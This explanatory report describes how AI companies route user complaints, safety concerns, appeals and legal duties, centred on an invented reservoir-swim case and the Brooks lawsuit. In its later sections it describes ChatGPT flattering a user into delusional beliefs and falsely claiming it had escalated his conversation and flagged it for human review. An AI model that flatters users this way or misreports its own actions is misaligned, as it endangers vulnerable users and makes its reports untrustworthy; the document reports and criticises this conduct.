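# How safety and user concerns are escalated inside AI companies

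## Who raises concerns and what the main terms mean

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, constantly receive reports of problems with their products. These range from a customer's trouble logging in to an engineer's concern that a new model is about to be released with a safeguard missing. Escalation means passing such a concern to someone with more authority or expertise to decide what to do. A help desk or an enforcement team closes most user complaints. A few matters reach executives, an internal safety council or the board of directors, who can hold back a release or change a policy.

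How a company routes a concern depends a good deal on who reports it and how they describe it. In an invented case, a man tells a chatbot that he wants to swim alone across a cold reservoir at night and that he does not much care how it ends. The chatbot praises his courage and helps him pick a date. He turns back halfway across, and the next day he writes to the company that its chatbot encouraged him to do something that could have killed him. Depending on who picks it up, the conversation could become a support ticket, a flag on his account, an employee's safety concern or a question for a safety council.

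### Where concerns come from

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new AI laws, lists the ways a potential "AI safety incident" can come to light: automated monitoring, escalation by employees, feedback from users (including support tickets and reporting forms), notices from regulators or the press, and the company's own review of activity on and off its platform. Staff then judge whether the event qualifies, how severe it is and which teams to notify. On paper, a user's support ticket and an engineer's warning can therefore enter the same procedure, but the framework does not explain how a help desk should recognise the rare ticket that belongs in it.

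Users are the most obvious source of concerns, since they see what the model wrote. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists an e-mail address where they can report safety issues and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Families are less able to raise concerns because they often have no access to the conversation and learn of it late, if at all. OpenAI plans to notify parents when it pauses a teenager's account for repeatedly discussing violence, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. The same article cites the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when teenagers' accounts held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

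Outside researchers deliberately look for faults. Companies invite some of them to do "red teaming", which means trying to make a system misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem first. In its account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. Other researchers look for faults without being invited, and Anthropic has a disclosure form for security vulnerabilities and runs bug bounty programmes, which reward people for finding flaws. A red teamer can report a problem while the company is still deciding whether to release a model, but by the time the swimmer complains, thousands of other people may have had similar conversations.

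Automated monitoring can raise a concern without anyone complaining. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company searches for possible violations with classifiers (programs that sort content into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. These tools produce flags, which are signals that a conversation or account may break the rules or show danger. In the invented case, before the man went near the water, a classifier might have flagged the remark about not caring how it ends. But a flag alone is weak evidence. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that automated systems can detect worrying signals without fully capturing intent or nuance, so it has people review flagged activity in context.

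Employees and contractors can see test results, launch schedules and the arguments made before a decision, and outsiders can't. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and the "extended workforce", meaning people who work for OpenAI through another employer. OpenAI asks this last group to report suspected misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

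### Who receives them

Companies publish much more about the top of this structure than about the bottom. OpenAI's governance framework lists a safety council, a board committee and several senior officers, but does not include a reporting line for support or for trust and safety. The best available guide for those teams is how software companies usually organize them.

Support, or the help desk, handles individual users' problems, such as a billing issue, a fault, a lost password or a bad answer. Software often does much of this work. Support usually reports to an executive in charge of operations or customer service.

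Trust and safety staff write the rules for users, watch for breaches, and warn, suspend or ban accounts. They commonly report to a senior executive for safety, product or legal affairs. OpenAI calls these teams "platform safety", and Anthropic calls its team Safeguards. OpenAI (2025), an update on the company's voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, says that its platform safety teams pass what they learn back to upstream safety teams. A pattern of small complaints can therefore lead to a change in a model even if no single complaint reaches senior management.

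Investigators look into particular people. Those who investigate users usually work in trust and safety or security. OpenAI assigns allegations against staff to Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. The investigator then takes the findings to the appropriate manager, and the two settle the outcome and any discipline.

Compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own policies. They typically answer to a chief compliance officer or the company's top lawyer. In its announcement of its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) states that its compliance staff also run the Integrity Line, a hotline the company opened in April 2024 through which staff can report anonymously. Compliance tracks each concern, brings in experts and, where it can, tells the person who reported it the outcome. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders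 at AI companies, reviewed the policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It welcomed Compliance's central role but found its independence from the legal department, human resources and executives ambiguous. That independence matters because company lawyers owe their duty to the company, which may have reasons to keep a report quiet.

A safety council is a group of staff from different departments who review models and safeguards and advise the leadership. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Executives make the decisions the council advises on, and the chief executive answers to the board. The board oversees the executives, often through committees. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees major model releases, and an Audit Committee, which may hear of serious misconduct. Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees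 have no financial stake in the company and can elect members of its board.

### Four questions about one conversation

A support agent, a trust and safety reviewer, an investigator and a safety council could all read the transcript of the reservoir conversation, but each would be trying to answer a different question.

Routine support aims to solve the individual user's problem. The swimmer's message becomes a ticket, and an agent or automated assistant might apologise, suggest sources of help and show him how to report a response. If he replies that he is satisfied, the support desk can close the ticket, even though the model may still encourage the next person who proposes the same swim.

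Enforcement staff want to know whether this account broke the rules. OpenAI's reviewers can dismiss a flag or give it low priority, send it for closer human review, or act against the account where they find a serious violation. A user who thinks that the company got it wrong can make an enforcement appeal, which is a request to reconsider a warning, suspension or ban. The reservoir case fits this process badly. The man probably broke no rule, and the behaviour he complains about was the chatbot's. A reviewer who sees only the flag could correctly find no violation and leave the complaint exactly where it was. (The reviewer might also see a man in danger, which is a separate reason to act.)

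A misconduct investigation examines whether an employee, contractor or supplier broke the rules. Suppose an engineer hears of the complaint and discovers that a colleague knowingly switched off a required safeguard to meet a launch date. OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, along with fraud, harassment and theft. An investigator would collect documents and interview those involved.

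Suppose instead that nobody broke a rule. Managers agreed in a properly run meeting to make the chatbot warmer and more encouraging, and the engineer believes this change made it encourage dangerous plans. The engineer has an AI safety concern, which is a good-faith worry that a model, product or safeguard could cause harm, whether or not anyone broke a rule. This concern calls for governance review, in which a body examines whether a company decision about a system is sound. That body either decides the matter or formally advises those who do.

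When an OpenAI employee escalates a safety concern, Compliance and subject-matter experts first try to establish whether the right people have made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. This is a narrower question than whether the decision is sound. If the answer is yes, the matter can stop there. Otherwise, they can pass it to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The engineer could therefore learn that the right people had considered the chatbot's new manner, without anyone having reviewed the merits again.

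Misconduct and safety concerns are also harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its own safety framework as an example of a safety concern, but it lists an intentional violation of safety policy under misconduct. The difference is the colleague's intent, which the engineer often cannot know. It helps that Compliance accepts both kinds of report.

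### What a frontier safety framework is

Several escalation routes exist largely to enforce frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced ("frontier") models for, and what it does when a model reaches them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes the typical concern as catastrophe from chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of human control over a system. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.

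The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the mechanism most clearly. Staff work out how a model could lead to severe harm, describe in advance the level of capability at which the risk would rise meaningfully, and test models against it. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to release a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. These terms may soon change because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

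Some AI companies' safety policies contain more commitments than others. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included some safeguard on deployment and some means of accountability. Nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight for halting its development.

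Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded with a second document. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the legal requirements and keeps the RSP as its voluntary policy. OpenAI divides its governance framework and Preparedness Framework in much the same way. An employee who believes the company has broken a safety commitment may therefore need to know which document contains the commitment.

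Anyone can read a company's safety framework, but usually only insiders can see whether staff ran the promised tests and whether managers waited for the results. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak. Anthropic has an anonymous channel specifically for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

The reservoir swim shows how much these frameworks leave out. OpenAI's governance framework gives, as an example of severe harm, a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One man's dangerous swim is far below that. An engineer could still raise it as an AI safety concern, because OpenAI defines those to include any risk of harm to customers, but the SAG would have no capability threshold to measure it against. The case for taking it to the council would be stronger if many similar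 reports suggested that a safeguard had failed across a whole model. The council would then have to advise on whether that model should stay on release unchanged, which was not at issue in the swimmer's own ticket.

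## How a user's complaint is received and answered

The swimmer in the invented case could send his complaint through a support chat, a feedback button under the chatbot's answer, a web form or, at some companies, an e-mail address. His choice largely determines who reads it and whether he hears back. OpenAI and Anthropic publish instructions for most of these routes. Google's Gemini, Meta AI and xAI's Grok have similar buttons.

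### Support chats, report buttons and mailboxes

According to OpenAI's *How can I contact support?*, a user opens a chat on the help site and talks to a virtual assistant, and a human agent may join if the assistant can't resolve the issue. OpenAI doesn't give a waiting time there or explain how anyone decides that the assistant has failed. This may work well for a billing error, since the user can see whether the refund arrived. The swimmer's complaint is harder to sort, and if the system counted an apology as resolving it, no member of staff would read it.

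OpenAI also has a telephone line, which an AI agent answers. OpenAI's *AI phone support* warns that the agent cannot submit a report, start an escalation or an account review, connect the caller to a person or guarantee a follow-up. If the swimmer described the whole episode by phone, he would still have to fill in a form elsewhere to make a complaint. OpenAI may keep the recording, but it separates calls from callers' phone numbers and could not retrieve his call for him later.

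OpenAI directs users to report safety issues through the reporting tool inside ChatGPT or a web form. The swimmer would tap the thumbs-down icon under the message, choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts, as OpenAI explains on its help page about reporting content. Because he reports from the message itself, staff should not have to work out which answer he means. Users can report shared conversations, advertisements and GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT built by other users) in much the same way.

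OpenAI names one team that may read these reports, the Model Quality team, which may review websites and other content that users report and add filters so that ChatGPT relies less on unreliable sources. The company does not say who reads reports that ChatGPT encouraged something dangerous, or promise that a person will read them.

OpenAI aims to review user reports as quickly as possible, but it promises only to tell people "as appropriate" whether it took enforcement action as a result. Retraining the model to stop praising swimming alone at night would not count as enforcement, so the swimmer might hear nothing even if his report led to the change he wanted.

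OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* (2026) gives British users a firmer target. The company aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints within ten business days, though complex ones may take longer. It follows up only if it needs more information or has something further to share, so a user could wait two weeks without knowing whether OpenAI had dismissed the report, acted on it or not yet opened it.

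Anthropic asks people who write to its safety mailbox, usersafety@anthropic.com, to include enough detail to replicate the problem, but it does not say who reads the messages or when they will answer. Providing that detail is much easier for a jailbreak, which a researcher can often reduce to a single prompt, than for a conversation that turned dangerous over several hours. A user reporting such a conversation would do better to send the whole transcript.

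OpenAI takes privacy requests through a separate online portal. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives a company one month to answer such requests, with up to two more months if they are complex or numerous. A user there therefore has a clearer right to a reply when asking for a copy of their personal data than when complaining about what the chatbot told them.

### What researchers can expect

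Anthropic makes more definite promises to people who find security flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) commits the company to acknowledging a report within three business days, evaluating it promptly and telling the researcher if it agrees that a flaw exists. The policy also offers a "safe harbour": Anthropic won't take legal action against people who, in its sole judgement, acted in good faith and followed its rules. Researchers must do no more than is needed to prove the flaw, stay out of other people's accounts and describe only one flaw in each report.

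They must also keep the flaw secret until Anthropic gives written notice. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but a researcher who has to wait for the company's notice has little say over the timing.

Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three days covers technical faults in its websites and systems, such as a hole that lets an attacker send commands to a database. It excludes adversarial testing of the models and problems with the content of their answers, which Anthropic directs to its safety mailbox. A researcher who finds that Claude gives lethal advice therefore cannot expect an acknowledgement that quickly. The two are treated differently because engineers can usually confirm and close a database hole quickly, whereas complaints about answers are probably far more numerous and often require judgement. However,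 problems with answers may well be more dangerous than technical faults.

Some reports of faults in model safeguards do get better treatment than an ordinary complaint. According to Anthropic's *Executive Summary* (2026), the company pays for reports of weaknesses in its classifiers through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with security researchers. A technique that reliably defeats those classifiers could qualify for payment, but one bad answer to one user almost certainly would not. Google made a similar distinction in October 2025, when it opened a separate bounty programme for AI flaws but asked researchers to report jailbreaks and harmful content through its products' feedback tools. OpenAI takes encrypted reports of security problems under its Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy, according to its *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*.

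### One appeal, from notice to outcome

Enforcement appeals have a clearer procedure than complaints about answers. Business Today, for example, described how OpenAI handles suspected requests for child sexual abuse material. ChatGPT could wrongly classify a social worker's question about a case as such a request.

ChatGPT stops the conversation and displays a warning. If the user is signed in, it also hides the chat from her history and she cannot reopen it, so she loses easy access to the text that would best show the mistake.

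OpenAI may also temporarily suspend her account, which signs her out. Acknowledging the warning does not let her back in. She receives an e-mail with the reason for the suspension, its length, the steps she can take and a link to appeal. She uses the link to explain what her job is and what she was asking. Appealing does not restore her access, and since OpenAI sets no standard length for these suspensions, hers could end before anyone decides the appeal.

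She would still have good reason to appeal and try to get the first violation off her record, because repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions or, after a separate review, permanent closure. OpenAI says in the May 2026 version of its moderation rules that it "may reassess" a decision in light of new information and will reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. It gives no deadline apart from the UK page's ten-day target.

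It is less certain that a person will read her appeal. OpenAI stated in its EU transparency report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations, but her account is only suspended, and the May 2026 rules contain no promise of human review.

Anthropic asks banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, after which its Safeguards team "can further investigate". People who cannot log in cannot reach the form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* sets no deadline and says that replies are slower than usual because of a recent launch and a rise in e-mail. Users who have received only a warning appeal by e-mail, and a member of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can click a button to request a review. Banned users can still delete their accounts and export their data, although Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

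### How often appeals succeed

Anthropic publishes counts of bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and its *Platform Security* (2025) gives those for late 2024. The January 2026 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* gives the ban total for the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, which campaigns for people who have lost access to AI accounts, reproduces Anthropic's figures for appeals and reversals in the same period.

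| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and appeals rose at almost the same rate, staying at roughly 3.5 per hundred bans, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more thorough or more lenient. One large batch of wrongful bans that the company later reversed together would produce the same pattern. The totals don't show which of these happened.

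The 10.6% also can't be applied to every ban to show that Anthropic wrongly shut out 1.2 million accounts, because people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who registers a thousand accounts to send spam is unlikely to contest each ban, while a person who has done nothing wrong has good reason to appeal. The 42,000 reversals amount to about 0.4% of all bans. The true error rate can't be calculated from these figures, but it could be well above that, since some people with a good case never appeal and some who do appeal may lose wrongly.

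Timing adds further doubt, because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the one in which it arrived. The company may also have changed what it counts as a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), published that August, described bans for breaches of its Usage Policy. By January 2026, the company's description also covered breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves. This may just be fuller wording, but if the company did widen the count, the first row of the table is not comparable with the other two.

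Anthropic does not break these totals down by reason, or show how long appeals took or whether humans decided them. The totals do not include the swimmer, because he was never banned. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a comparable headline figure for complaints about what its chatbot wrote.

OpenAI publishes less on appeals in an accessible form. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government data requests and child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, but none for bans or appeals. The page links to spreadsheets that OpenAI files under EU law, which take some care to read. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that OpenAI counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content. It also records warnings under the heading for suspensions, so the suspension figures include people who only received a warning.

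### What the law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries, imposes the most detailed duties. Three of its articles matter most for complaints.

Article 16 applies to hosting services, which store information at a user's request. They must let anyone notify them electronically of content that the person considers illegal. If the person leaves contact details, the service must confirm that it received the notice. It must then decide carefully and not arbitrarily, tell the person what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automation.

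Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. When a platform removes content or suspends an account, it must give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. A person who reported content has the same right if they disagree with the platform's decision. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them by automation alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body, although that body cannot impose a binding settlement. The Act exempts most small companies from both articles.

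Whether these articles bind a chatbot depends on which part of it a user complains about. A GPT in OpenAI's public store looks much like content on a platform, but a private answer to one person does not, because the model wrote it and the Act was built around information that users supply. In its report for 2025, which covers ChatGPT, its search function, GPTs, a developer forum and the Sora 1 video tool, OpenAI acknowledges that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to fall within the Act, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Someone suspended from ChatGPT may therefore have a right to a supervised appeal, while the swimmer would struggle to show that Article 16 or 20 covers his complaint.

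The European Commission has since placed ChatGPT under stricter rules, but these do little to settle the question. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, and its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now lists 185.6 million for the six months to the end of September. Anthropic reported that its EU audience was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

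Designation requires risk assessments, yearly independent audits and a separate compliance function, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as the end of December 2026. Designation does not require an Article 20 complaints system, because the Act imposes that on platforms and not on search engines as such.

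The stricter rules could still help the swimmer indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function may count as a "related system" of the search engine, though this argument is untested. If it holds, OpenAI would have to assess the risks the chat function poses, including those to minors and to mental well-being. It could hardly do that well without looking at users' complaints, and its auditors could ask for the records.

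Article 12 of the DSA is less prominent but may matter more to ordinary users. It requires every intermediary service to give users a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI lists its AI support chat as the contact point for EU users, along with a telephone number that its AI agent answers. The arrangement may comply because the chat can bring in a human. The telephone line cannot, so reaching a human through these contacts depends on the chat assistant transferring users when it should.

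India's information technology rules of 2021 make a named person responsible for handling complaints. An intermediary must publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer. Under the original text, this officer had to acknowledge a complaint within 24 hours and resolve it within 15 days, but the government has since shortened some of these deadlines. The rules define an intermediary as someone who handles information on another person's behalf. A company could argue that its chatbot falls outside this definition because it composes its own answers.

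China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, leave less room for that argument because they were written for chatbots and similar tools. Article 15 requires providers to set up a convenient complaints channel, publish how they handle complaints and how long this takes, and tell complainants the outcome. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, where neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot. On paper, a user of a Chinese chatbot that encouraged a dangerous swim has a clearer right to learn the outcome of his complaint than a user of ChatGPT in Europe.

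### Evidence of failure

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users in September 2025. Its researchers opened an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and the other about eating disorders. ChatGPT's answers included fictional suicide notes and plans for a diet of about 500 calories a day. The next day the researchers reported each of the 20 most harmful answers, then watched the girl's inbox for two weeks. They received one reply, after seven days, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The reply did not identify which report it answered and offered no next step.

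This was a small test by a group that campaigns against technology companies, and its researchers sometimes told ChatGPT they needed the material for a presentation. All 20 reports came from one account, so OpenAI may have dealt with them together. The test measured only replies, and staff could have read every report without answering. Even so, it is hard to defend sending a child who reports suicide notes a single message that does not identify the report. It is doubtful that the silence broke Article 16, because that article covers illegal content and a ChatGPT answer can be harmful without being illegal.

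Support software can also misdirect users. In October 2025, ZDNET found that OpenAI's support bot described a reporting feature that did not exist. When Allan Brooks, a Canadian user, asked ChatGPT to report their conversation, it falsely promised to do so. Invented instructions can be worse than no reply, because a user who follows them may believe the company already has the complaint and not try another route.

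Some users have complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that they could not reach a person at the company behind a chatbot. The FTC does not resolve individual cases or verify complaints before recording them, so these complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens.

Users were still posting similar complaints on the OpenAI Developer Forum in November 2026. One asked how to reach a human when the system closed each ticket as soon as he replied. Another described eight support cases with conflicting instructions and no resolution. Satisfied customers rarely start threads about support, so the forum cannot show how common these experiences are.

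### The case for automation

The companies' best argument for answering users with an automated assistant is the number of people involved. OpenAI's search function alone reaches more than 185 million people a month in the EU, and Anthropic banned an average of about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026. An automated assistant can answer at any hour and in most languages, and it can solve many routine problems without making users wait for staff.

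OpenAI also defends automation on grounds of fairness. Its report for 2024 described a system that tracks each account's violations and automatically warns the user that termination may follow. OpenAI said the aim was to explain the rules at scale and to act promptly and consistently against repeat violators. Human agents typically reviewed the individual violations that could lead to a termination, and human raters periodically checked the classifiers for accuracy. Consistency is an advantage because two reviewers might treat the same conversation differently, but a consistent system also repeats its mistakes across every account.

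Scale is a better reason for automating bans than for automating appeals. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per case and works about 950 hours in half a year, checking all 11.4 million of Anthropic's bans from early 2026 would have taken about 2,000 full-time reviewers. Reading all 398,000 appeals would have taken about 70. The ten minutes is a guess, and difficult cases would take longer, but even at thirty minutes per appeal, a company of Anthropic's size could afford to have a person read every one.

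Outsiders cannot do the same calculation for complaints about answers, because the companies do not publish how many they receive. If there are millions, software has to do the first sorting. A person would then see the swimmer's message only if staff had set the software to forward complaints like his, which neither ask for a refund nor dispute a ban.

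## What happens when a user asks the chatbot to report a problem

The swimmer could also skip the forms and complain to the chatbot in the conversation that is already open. The chatbot would probably apologise and might promise to pass the complaint on, but it can't do so unless the company has connected it to a reporting system. In May 2025, ChatGPT made several such promises to Allan Brooks and had no way to keep them.

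### The Brooks conversation

Brooks, who founded a recruiting business in Ontario, had used ChatGPT since 2023 for e-mails and recipes. The most detailed account of what happened to him is Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, which sets out his claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It gives only Brooks's side but reproduces many of ChatGPT's messages.

The user first asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi. When the conversation moved on to number theory, ChatGPT praised his remarks as incredibly insightful. It helped him develop a theory in which numbers "emerge" over time, named the theory "chronoarithmics" and told him that it might explain some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics. Later it claimed that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications.

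Brooks spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and had doubts throughout. According to the complaint, he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". When he asked whether they were stuck in a role play, it cited the code he had been running as proof that they weren't. It helped him write warnings to bodies such as the US National Security Agency, and when nobody replied, it told him this was because the discoveries were so serious.

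Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing in his discoveries. When he described them, it put the chance that they were real at close to zero. He then confronted ChatGPT, which at first defended the theory but eventually said it had reinforced a false narrative.

Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's Trust and Safety team. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". In another conversation, it told him that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he demanded proof, it wrote that the conversation was now a "high-severity incident" awaiting human review, and listed grounds that included psychological harm and false technical validation.

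ChatGPT had made all this up. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher who had spent four years at OpenAI, later read the messages and found them so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained this ability since he left. An ordinary user could hardly have known that the messages were false. When Adler asked OpenAI, the company confirmed that ChatGPT had not gained the ability (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*).

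Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself and offered full transcripts. According to the complaint, he had to send several e-mails before a person answered. In *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, Landymore describes the replies as increasingly generic, such as advice on how to change the name ChatGPT called him. But the complaint quotes a support agent who told Brooks that his experience went beyond typical errors and highlighted "a critical failure in the safeguards".

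Both accounts can be accurate, since Brooks received several replies. At least one agent recognised how serious the case was, so the problem seems to have been more than a failure to understand him. Adler argues that support should have escalated the case to Trust and Safety instead of offering advice on settings.

### Adler's analysis

Brooks let Adler study his transcripts, which run to more than a million words. Adler published his analysis in October 2025. He read the text and ran it through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly. The classifiers check a chatbot's messages for behaviour that can reinforce delusions.

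The best-known results come from one conversation, in which ChatGPT sent Brooks more than 200 messages. The classifiers marked 90.9% of them as affirming that he was unique, 85.9% as showing unwavering agreement, 83.2% as over-validating him and 81.8% as constantly positive. Adler's chart covers only this conversation and includes a note that the rate varies between conversations, but Landymore presents two of the figures as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

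A message that calls the user a lone genius could easily count under all four headings, so the four percentages are not independent evidence. The chart also doesn't compare his scores with those from ordinary conversations. Chatbots are often agreeable, so high scores might be common among users who are well. To pick Brooks out, OpenAI would have needed to know how unusual his scores were, or combine them with other signs, such as how many hours he spent chatting.

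Adler's more modest claim is easier to defend. He told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the over-validation, but that this signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The classifiers clearly existed, but it is less certain whether OpenAI was using them on live conversations. Landymore notes that the company had not said it was.

### Why a chatbot promises what it cannot do

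A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of writing, in which people who receive a serious complaint often reply that they have passed it on. The model may therefore give the same reply even if it hasn't passed anything on. It generates statements about its own abilities the same way it generates any others, and they can be just as wrong.

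A model needs a tool to send a report. The developer describes a function to the model, such as one that opens a support ticket, and the model can then write a request in a set format. Ordinary software outside the model reads the request, creates the ticket and returns the result to the conversation. Without that software, the model can write "I have escalated this" without sending a report.

OpenAI's classifiers can flag a conversation, but they work separately from ChatGPT, which has no access to the flagging system, according to Futurism's report on Adler's analysis. Brooks's messages may have triggered an automatic flag, which would make part of ChatGPT's claim true by luck. But ChatGPT could have written the same words if there had been no flag, and a flag does not guarantee that a person will read the conversation.

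The report button sends a report to OpenAI, whereas typing "report this" into the chat only sends the model another message. The two look similar to a user, so a chatbot without a reporting tool should say that it can't report anything and explain where the button is.

Asking the chatbot for proof doesn't solve the problem. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appear while people use a chatbot, describes a participant who asked about seller fees on an online marketplace. The chatbot gave specific rates and presented them as current. When the participant tried to verify them, it claimed to have checked the marketplace's help centre that day, which it could not do. The participant then saw a second warning about this false claim and reported learning that the fees might be wrong.

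Brooks had no such warning when he demanded proof. The most reliable evidence that a company has received a report comes from outside the conversation, such as a confirmation e-mail from the company. A reference number in the chat is weaker evidence because a model can invent one.

### How common false reports are

The Brooks case shows that a chatbot can falsely claim to have escalated a problem and add convincing detail when the user challenges the claim. One case can't show how often this happens, and the larger studies provide only part of the answer.

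*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. It used a language model to sort the posts and identified 6,623 cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect or want. In some cases, the agent falsely claimed to have completed an action. People tend to post about experiences that annoyed or surprised them, so the posts show what users complain about but don't measure how often agents fail.

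The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. False escalation is a good example. Brooks could not look inside OpenAI to see whether anyone had received his report, whereas a programmer can open a file to see whether an agent changed it. A user who believes the chatbot has already escalated a problem also has little reason to report it themselves.

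*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined cases closer to Brooks's. It analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One category covered messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, for example by implying that it had taken an action it could not take.

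The study does not give a reliable rate for this category. A language model labelled the messages, and its agreement with human readers for this category was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The human readers agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.45. The sample is small and not fully independent of the Brooks case, because Brooks helped the researchers find participants.

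The number of people at risk could be large. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The estimate does not show how many of them asked ChatGPT to report something. Raicu also quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

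### The lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

Brooks is suing OpenAI and Altman in a California state court. His lawyers come from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, as Moore and colleagues note. He seeks damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

Tech Justice Law Project's complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep people talking, through constant agreement, a human-like manner and a memory feature that was on by default. It alleges that OpenAI knew this would cause psychosis in some users and did not warn them. It also argues that the company could have stopped Brooks's conversations, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Detecting a delusion is harder than recognising a request for lyrics, so OpenAI's ability to block those requests doesn't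 show that it could reliably have identified Brooks's delusion.

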